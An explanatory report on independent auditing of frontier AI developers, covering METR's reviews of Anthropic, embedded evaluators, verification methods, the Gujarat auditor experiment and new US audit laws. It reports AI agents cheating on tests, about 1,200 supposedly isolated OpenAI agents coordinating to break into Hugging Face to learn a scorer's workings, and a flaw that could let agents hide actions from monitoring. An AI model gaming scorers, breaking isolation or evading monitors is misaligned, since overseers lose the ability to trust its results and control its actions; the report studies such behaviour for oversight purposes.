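METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

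Readers can no longer check several important steps. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, according to Rodriguez. It also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, such as limits on computing power or data, that might slow progress. METR reported seeing no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but said its view had changed several times as it learned more, and readers can't see what changed it. The detailed description of METR's data is also missing, which makes it harder to judge what METR might have overlooked.

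METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read it differently, so these gaps matter more than they would if the evidence had clearly pointed one way. In that case, a trusted summary would have been nearly as good as the evidence itself.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions the day the assessment came out. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but was still weighing the pros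 and cons. He also promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace and of where it stood against its policy.

His argument is strong against publishing details that others could copy, such as which research methods gained the most from AI, but it doesn't rule out letting a second group of experts read the full report in confidence. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and wants Congress to subpoena the complete version.

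Outsiders also can't infer from Anthropic's commercial interests whether the missing evidence would make the acceleration look larger or smaller. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and faster progress might have attracted investors but also alarmed regulators.

### Checks on OpenAI, Google and Meta

Anthropic is the only company whose own risk reports METR has reviewed, but METR has checked other developers in different ways. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested the model and had the company fill in an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. An AI-assisted review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but found many cases of cheating.

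That report had redactions too. Lucas Sato of METR listed them as details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. None affected METR's conclusions. Fifteen months later, METR's public report on Anthropic left out most of its best evidence. In that project METR was studying how a company does research, not just testing one model, so it had many more secrets to protect. Deeper access may often make a report harder for outsiders to check.

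METR assessed the risk from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release in November 2025, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR had also reviewed the methods OpenAI used to assess its openly downloadable gpt-oss models.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents that might cause harm from inside the companies that use them. The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought, and examine private evidence. METR asked what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

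This differs from reviewing a risk report because METR chose the questions and did not have to follow a company's argument. It first wrote a private report for each of the four competing companies. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains that the companies could then decide which private evidence METR published, but had no editorial control. METR said that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

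METR also investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

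This investigation showed that a basic assumption about the test was false. The 1,200 agents could learn from one another, so an evaluator who treated them as independent trials would have made the result look far more precise than it was. The investigation did not produce a risk rating.

### What METR's agreement is worth

The four reviews of Anthropic's reports gave these results:

| Report | Conclusion | Reasoning | Corrections |
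|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on sabotage, 2025 | Confirmed | Three significant issues left after revisions | Anthropic revised the text before publication |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Confirmed | Several supporting claims weak | METR noted misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Confirmed, using other evidence | Inadequate to support the conclusion | A missing survey answer was not a "no" |
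| Automated research, August 2026 | Low risk confirmed, but threshold verdict in doubt | Public version understated the acceleration | "Roughly two" more informative than "less than two" |

METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating every time. This is good evidence that the models it reviewed were not very dangerous, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's risk reports are reliable. For both February 2026 reports, METR's confidence depended partly on facts that Anthropic could not have had when it released Opus 4.6, such as the model's record in public use. Anthropic's survey might well have produced the same results even if that model had been dangerous.

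The corrections in the last three rows all made the situation look less safe than Anthropic had suggested. If errors were equally likely in either direction, all three would point this way one time in eight. This is only weak evidence of bias, particularly since a reviewer looking for hidden dangers will notice errors that understate risk more readily than errors that overstate it.

The table also can't show whether Anthropic's reports are better or worse than its competitors'. Readers know about the flaws in Anthropic's reports because the company let METR compare the reports with private evidence and publish its criticisms. A developer that never invites such a review will have no such corrections, however many errors its reports contain.

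## How can an outsider verify a safety figure or a claim of competence?

METR could correct Anthropic's reports because it had seen evidence that the public had not. The conclusions an outsider can draw depend on access to such evidence, the time available, and how much the outsider must still take on trust.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. The table summarises the levels and how feasible Brundage and colleagues judged each to be in January 2026.

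| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks or months with one system through its API, with safety filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | Standard tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Yes, in early pilots |
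| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months with partial access to the models' internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | By early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years with full access to all models and the authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has done no secret training run above an agreed size | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
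| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous access, with tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

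An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can find carelessness but is less likely to find fraud. An AAL-2 auditor, for example, could discover that a company had published only its favourable results, but could easily miss a secret training run. An AAL-3 auditor would probably notice a large secret run, because the company would have to account for its computing power. Only AAL-4 would satisfy someone who believes the company will cheat whenever it can. Governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

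For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. According to METR (2025), much of the evidence for that review was already in the public version of Anthropic's report.

An accurate audit of one model can also give the wrong impression of the company. Suppose an auditor finds that a public chatbot has strong safeguards, while the company's engineers use an internal version with fewer filters and permission to change code. The finding is true, but most of the risk lies in the internal version. Findings also go out of date when a company changes a filter or gives a model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings,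 and to expire when those conditions change.

### Anthropic's three tiers of access

In October 2026 Anthropic set out three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish, Reuters reports. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them in public. Evaluators in the highest tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

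METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, so it lacks the full access that AAL-3 requires. Its access seems closest to AAL-2.

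METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic being able to veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may question a redaction publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information. This right may be useful even if METR never uses it, because Anthropic has to expect a public complaint about any redaction it can't justify.

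Three weeks after Anthropic announced these terms, METR published its assessment of the company's acceleration without most of its best evidence. METR had started that project in August, under an agreement that allowed broader redactions, so the missing evidence doesn't show that the "narrow" categories are broad in practice. A report METR does entirely under the October terms would be a better test.

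### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI first offered evaluators less freedom in negotiations than they had promised. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

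Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Either measure could make the evaluations less informative, because staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't compare it with others.

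More than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. Even an evaluator with all three may hold back criticism, because the developer decides whether to invite it again. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged a similar pressure after they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

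### Can six people audit a frontier developer?

Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that METR's staff can't verify Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic had compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell said banks get bigger, rotating teams with decades of experience behind them. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents, and called the likely result "sampling error dressed up as assurance". John Strand, who owns another security firm, was much more positive and hoped the arrangement would become standard.

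Krell is right that six people can only sample, and Anthropic's own staff can't read everything their AI agents produce either. But sampling works well when the auditor draws records at random from a complete list. For a large collection, the strength of the conclusion depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the collection, so 59 records can support about as strong a conclusion for a collection of 100,000 as for one of 2,000.

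His objection is stronger if METR's staff read whatever they have time for, or whatever employees point them to. Such a sample may not be representative, and no formula can correct for that. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare, serious incidents. If one record in 10,000 describes such an incident, a random sample of 59 has about a 0.6% chance of including one. Evaluators need to search for these incidents directly and use random samples to check routine work.

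### OpenAI's matching pledge

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its monitoring of internal agents. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices that never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report but the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

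In November, OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists their tasks and the main limits, most of which thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, who can talk freely only to approved staff |
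| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards good results) | One training run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

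These assessors can see more than most outside testers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they can access, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. But none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

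Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company influence over which staff accounts reach the public.

thezvi welcomed the programme but concluded that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR, for example, may find out a great deal about misbehaviour in one training run without learning whether the right people reviewed the resulting model before release.

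### How to check a metric

The most direct way to check a score is to repeat the test. An outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the grading rules. The Frontier Model Forum advises concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, since repeating everything takes a lot of time and computing power. Repeating a test can expose mistakes in how the developer ran it, which a review of the design alone would miss, but not flaws in the design itself, because the outsider copies it. Epoch AI has repeated public capability tests, but outsiders seldom repeat a developer's own safety tests.

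An outsider should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Suppose a developer reports that a model refused 90% of 200 harmful requests, and the outsider gets 86% on another 200 of the same kind. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the outsider has no good reason to accuse the developer of misreporting. With 2,000 requests each, the same gap would almost certainly be real.

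An outsider can read the raw logs to see how a developer arrived at its score. The logs can contain the prompts, the model's reasoning and answers, its use of tools, and the grades, so a reader can notice that a tool failed or that a grader marked a dangerous answer as safe. METR read models' unedited reasoning for its Frontier Risk Report.

The logs must also be complete. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but needed six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Less careful investigators could have analysed the first set without noticing the gaps.

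An auditor can look for gaps in a company's test logs by comparing them with records the company keeps for other reasons. If the computing records show that a test used 1,000 hours of chip time and the logs account for only 700, the auditor should ask about the other 300. Brundage and colleagues warn that tracking computing power is technically difficult, so auditors at the lower levels may have to take the company's figures on trust.

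Outsiders can also run tests that the developer has never seen, such as UK AISI's sabotage scenarios. If a model refuses 97% of the requests in the developer's test but only 80% of new ones, the developer may have trained it on the test or on very similar requests, or the new requests may be harder. To find out which, the outsider can give both sets to another company's model. If that model does about equally well on both, the new requests probably aren't harder, and the developer's 97% is a poor guide to real use.

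This method works only once if the developer can record the new questions and train on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer can't monitor. OpenMined's PySyft uses secure hardware to hide the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. OpenMined has tried it with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

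Private interviews can reveal problems that nobody wrote down. An auditor might separately ask an engineer, a reviewer and a manager to describe the last time someone delayed a release over a safety concern. If their accounts differ, or nobody can remember a case, the auditor has reason to examine the release procedure more closely. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. METR interviewed staff for its acceleration assessment, and in October it proposed that all developers allow private interviews, as Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. An interview is much less useful if a manager sits in or chooses who may speak.

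All of these checks could still apply to the wrong model. A company might give the auditor a different version from the one it gives customers, perhaps because of an innocent last-minute change like the one Google DeepMind made to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Auditors could use cryptography to rule this out. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and the company stores them in a file. A program can turn that file into a short code called a hash, which changes if even one of the numbers does. The process would have three steps:

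1. The auditor tests the model and records the hash of its weights.
2. The chips that serve customers calculate the hash of the file they have loaded and send it to the auditor with a digital signature that is very hard to forge (hardware attestation).
3. The auditor compares the two hashes. If they match, the weights are the same, and the company has not had to reveal them.

The company could still change the filters or standing instructions around the model, so the auditor would need hashes of those too. The auditor also has to trust the chips. Brundage and colleagues include hardware attestation in AAL-4, along with taking sample chips apart to look for tampering, and consider that level infeasible today. At AAL-2, an auditor can instead give both versions the same prompts and compare the answers statistically. This needs no special hardware but could miss a small change.

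### How to check competence

Employers in other industries have several ways to test whether people can do their jobs, but no frontier developer appears to have published results from any such test of its safety staff.

The simplest test of competence is a work sample, in which a candidate does a typical piece of the job, such as grading old reports, and an examiner marks the result. A simulator exercise adds time pressure and unexpected events, as in the tests for reactor operators and airline pilots. For an AI evaluator, the examiner could run a copy of the test system, break a tool halfway through, and watch what the evaluator does. Either exercise covers only the situations the examiner chose, so an evaluator who handles the broken tool well could still miss a badly written question.

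People also know when they are taking an exam. An unannounced drill shows how they respond on an ordinary day, which is why hospitals stage simulated cardiac arrests without warning the staff. OpenAI could have used such a drill to prepare for the incident in which an alarm went off and nobody stopped the training run for two and a half hours. A manager could set off a harmless test alarm at a random hour, then record when someone noticed it, what they thought it meant, and whether they had the authority to act.

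Planted faults can show how well people spot problems during their normal work. Airport security systems, for example, insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A developer could add known errors to its test results, such as a wrong answer key or a transcript with a failed tool, and count how many its evaluators find. It would need to list every planted error so that it could remove them all before anyone used the results to decide on a release.

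The count also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose evaluators find 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also find six real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, those six are about 60% of the total:

6 / 0.6 = 10.

About four real errors would then remain. With only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so the total number of real errors could be from about eight to 15. Chance in the count of real errors widens that range further. If the real errors are subtler than the planted ones, the estimate will be too low.

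METR and Redwood similarly looked for ways around OpenAI's monitoring. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from it. They did not test the competence of the people who run the system.

In double marking, two people grade the same work without seeing each other's marks. Universities use it for exams, and some breast cancer screening programmes have two specialists read each X-ray. AISI, a government body, did a version of this when its staff checked an AI grader by reviewing work it had flagged as sabotage.

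The results of double marking need care, because two graders can agree often by chance. Suppose each passes 90% of reports at random, without reading them. They will both pass a report 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of reports. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

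If the graders agree on 90% of reports, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 90% is less impressive than it sounds. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove the graders right, because they may have learned the same mistake from the same course.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer claims, "All our evaluators are certified and every release was reviewed." An auditor has three months to check this and can read internal records and interview and test staff, which makes this roughly an AAL-2 audit.

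She first has to decide what the claim means, because the company might count only people with "evaluator" in their job title and only models that it sells. She defines an evaluator as anyone who built, ran or graded a safety test in the past year, and a release as any new model, or change to a model's safeguards, that reached customers or the company's own staff. She also asks what the certificate requires, and learns that it requires a multiple-choice exam on the company's safety framework.

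Next she needs complete lists of evaluators and releases. She can't rely on the company's lists, because a release that everyone forgot to review may also be missing from the list of releases. She therefore makes her own from records the company keeps for other purposes. The company lists 48 evaluators, but the test logs contain the names of 55 people, and the other seven are contractors. The company lists 640 releases, but the system that installs new versions shows 700, and the missing 60 were all for internal use.

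There are only 55 evaluators, so she can check them all. All 48 employees hold valid certificates, but none of the 7 contractors do, so only 87% of the evaluators are certified. The first half of the claim is true only of the employees, not of everyone who does the tests.

Checking 700 reviews would take too long, so she draws 59 at random from her own list. Before opening any, she writes down what will count as a defect: a missing review, a review dated after the release, a reviewer who also ran the tests, or no record of the evidence the reviewer saw. She finds no defects.

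If 5% of all reviews were defective, each draw would have a 95% chance of being clean. The chance of 59 clean draws in a row would be

0.95^59 ≈ 0.0485,

or just under 5%. With 58 draws it would be about 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that meets the usual standard. She can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the reviews are defective. (Because she is drawing from only 700 records, the evidence is slightly stronger than this.)

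That still allows up to 34 defective reviews among the 700. No sample can prove the company's claim that it reviewed "every" release, although a single missing review would disprove it. To allow for one defect and still claim a rate below 5%, she would have needed 93 records. She has to choose the sample size and the number of permitted defects in advance, because an auditor who keeps drawing records until the result looks good will overstate her confidence.

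She then checks whether the 59 reviews happened. She compares their dates with logs of who opened which document, and interviews several reviewers in private. The logs and interviews match the records. If the company had refused, without a good reason, to show her the logs, she should have counted the refusal against the company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

So far the auditor has shown that certified people signed reviews on time, but not that the reviews were any good. A reviewer who can't recognise a faulty test records a name, date and approval, just as an expert who finds nothing wrong does, so checking all 700 records wouldn't help her tell them apart.

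She therefore gives a work sample to 20 employees chosen at random from the list of evaluators. The sample is an old test of dangerous capabilities, which she has altered so that a tool stops working halfway through and the model looks safer. All 20 hold valid certificates, but 11 miss the fault and nine notice it (45%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 66%).

Suppose 40 of the 700 releases had relied on a test with a fault like this, and each had a single reviewer. At a detection rate of 45%, the reviewers would have caught about 18 and approved about 22, each with complete paperwork. The real rate could be lower, because people who know they are being tested may look harder than usual. It could be higher for more obvious faults, so she would need to test the reviewers with several kinds of fault to judge their competence in general.

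She reports that all the employees who evaluate models are certified but the contractors are not, and that about half of the certified employees she tested missed a serious fault. She also reports, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of releases lack a proper record of review. She states that she assumed the company had not forged its records. If it had forged all 700 reviews and the document logs, and the reviewers had lied to her, her sample would have looked just as clean.

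## Who makes sure that the auditors are competent and independent?

An audit is worth little if the auditor lacks the skill to do it or has a reason to please the company. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from a two-year experiment with the auditors who check factories for pollution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

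### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, many highly polluting plants in Gujarat have needed an audit every year. A team visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Under the old system, the plant chose the audit firm and paid it.

Each four-person audit team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified the teams every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore presumably skipping some of the measurements.

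The researchers worked with the regulator and put a random half of 473 plants under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
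- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below it. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%, to roughly 6% of audits.

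About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit.

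Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. Their false reports were therefore mainly due to incentives rather than a lack of skill, which is why recertifying them every two years had not solved the problem.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Two years is also too short to rule out that auditors would eventually collude with the people who check them.

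### What carries over to AI

Paying auditors from a central fund would be the easiest change to copy. Governments could raise the money through a levy on frontier developers. Even an evaluator that takes no fees, such as METR, can depend on a developer's help. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of California state senator Jerry McNerney. OpenAI provided the credits for free. A central fund could have bought them, so METR would not have needed a favour from the company it was investigating.

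Random assignment is harder to copy because so few organisations can audit a frontier developer. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. AI evaluators also specialise, so a lottery could waste their expertise, for example by assigning SecureBio, which specialises in biology, to investigate whether a model schemes against its developer. A public body could instead draw at random from a short list for each subject. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to learn about a client, as they would at a frontier developer.

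Back-checks work best when two people can measure the same thing in the same way. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same places in the plant. A second AI team could similarly rerun a test or regrade a set of transcripts, but it would be harder to back-check a judgement that a model's risk is "low", because two competent teams might disagree and nobody would know which was right.

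The small number of audits also weakens random checks as a deterrent. If an auditor falsifies ten audits, and each has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one gets checked is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

An auditor who falsifies three audits has only a 49% chance of having at least one of them back-checked. With so few frontier developers, it would make sense to back-check every audit. The checks would also catch honest mistakes, so they would test competence as well as independence.

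The experiment provides less evidence about embedded evaluators. Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, whereas METR's staff have desks at Anthropic. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo said that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also said that auditors need access to people more than to documents. It is hard to give them that access without risking their independence. Rotating the evaluators would help, but some of the knowledge they had built up would be lost.

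### Should verifiers compete for clients?

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wants governments to license independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government would decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve, and the IVOs would work out how to test for them. A developer that volunteered for certification by an IVO would get some protection from lawsuits. An IVO that failed to uphold the government's standards could lose its licence.

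Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would keep technical facts separate from political choices. Competition is also supposed to improve the science, because each IVO would have a reason to develop better tests than its rivals.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that IVOs would compete on speed and cost instead. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more lenient competitor if an agency hesitated to award the top rating. The agencies had government approval, as the IVOs would. He also points out that under Fathom's plan, an IVO could punish a developer only by withdrawing the developer's certificate, which would lose the IVO a paying client.

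Gujarat's old system supports Scholl's argument, because it also let companies shop for a lenient auditor. Scholl believes that assigning auditors at random would destroy the competition that is meant to drive innovation. The Gujarat trial suggests that some competition can survive, because the auditors no longer competed for clients but did compete for a bonus based on accuracy. However, the bonus rewarded them for applying a standard method well, not for inventing a better one, so a government that assigned IVOs at random might have to fund research into new tests separately.

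Scholl's point about delay is harder to answer. The rating agencies kept their market share for years before anyone penalised them for bad ratings, and even then the penalties never threatened their survival. AI auditors could be in a similar position. If a lenient auditor approved a model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, there would still be about an 82% chance of ten years passing without one, leaving the auditor's reputation intact. Gujarat's back-checks worked much faster because they didn't depend on harm occurring first.

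Customers may not demand strict audits either. Scholl expects some AI customers to prefer a lightly checked product because other people would bear much of the risk, whereas someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code.

Brundage and colleagues agree that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. But they still want private auditors, partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments' expertise and speed. They called for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. This would be a major change, because in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

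### California's rules for auditors

California adopted a version of the IVO idea in SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. As in Fathom's plan, developers don't have to hire an IVO. But under the final law, a good audit gives no immunity from lawsuits. In court, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

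The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology well, but their employers would benefit from lenient criteria.

A second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit whether an AI system's controls comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor must describe its services and procedures and list any relevant certificates it holds. The law doesn't require it to hold a certificate or pass a test.

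ISO/IEC 42006 is the international standard for firms that certify AI management systems. The table compares it with the two Californian laws.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply to become IVOs | Anyone on the register | Certification bodies |
| Competence | The agency considers the applicant's methods and whether its staff have "sufficient technical expertise" | The auditor must make sure its team has the necessary skills | The certification body must make sure its auditors are competent |
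| Who pays | The audited company may pay market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result | The audited company may pay reasonable compensation | Normally the audited company |
| Who can remove an auditor | The agency | The agency, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal | The national accreditation body can withdraw accreditation |

All three let the audited company pay, and neither Californian law stops a developer from choosing its own auditor. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was an employee of the company with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. People may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it, but they can start the day after the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to work there may therefore still be reluctant to upset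 anyone at the company.

AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's standards on independence and competence instead of the bill's. If they break the law, the accountancy board investigates them, not the agency. Accountants have long experience of checking records, but no accounting qualification shows that someone can judge the quality of a dangerous-capability test.

Of the three, the ISO/IEC system comes closest to testing auditors in practice. National accreditation bodies normally watch some of a certification body's audits before and after they accredit it. But these audits cover a company's management system, so an auditor could do them well without being able to evaluate a model.

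### Laws and pledges that require audits

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require this, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit rules take effect separately.

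Illinois's AI safety law requires developers to hire their own auditors, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Developers will presumably also pay for the audits, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The law will create steady demand for auditors, but if developers can choose freely among them, it will also reward lenient ones. How well the law works will depend on what proof of competence Illinois requires and whether the state removes auditors who do poor work.

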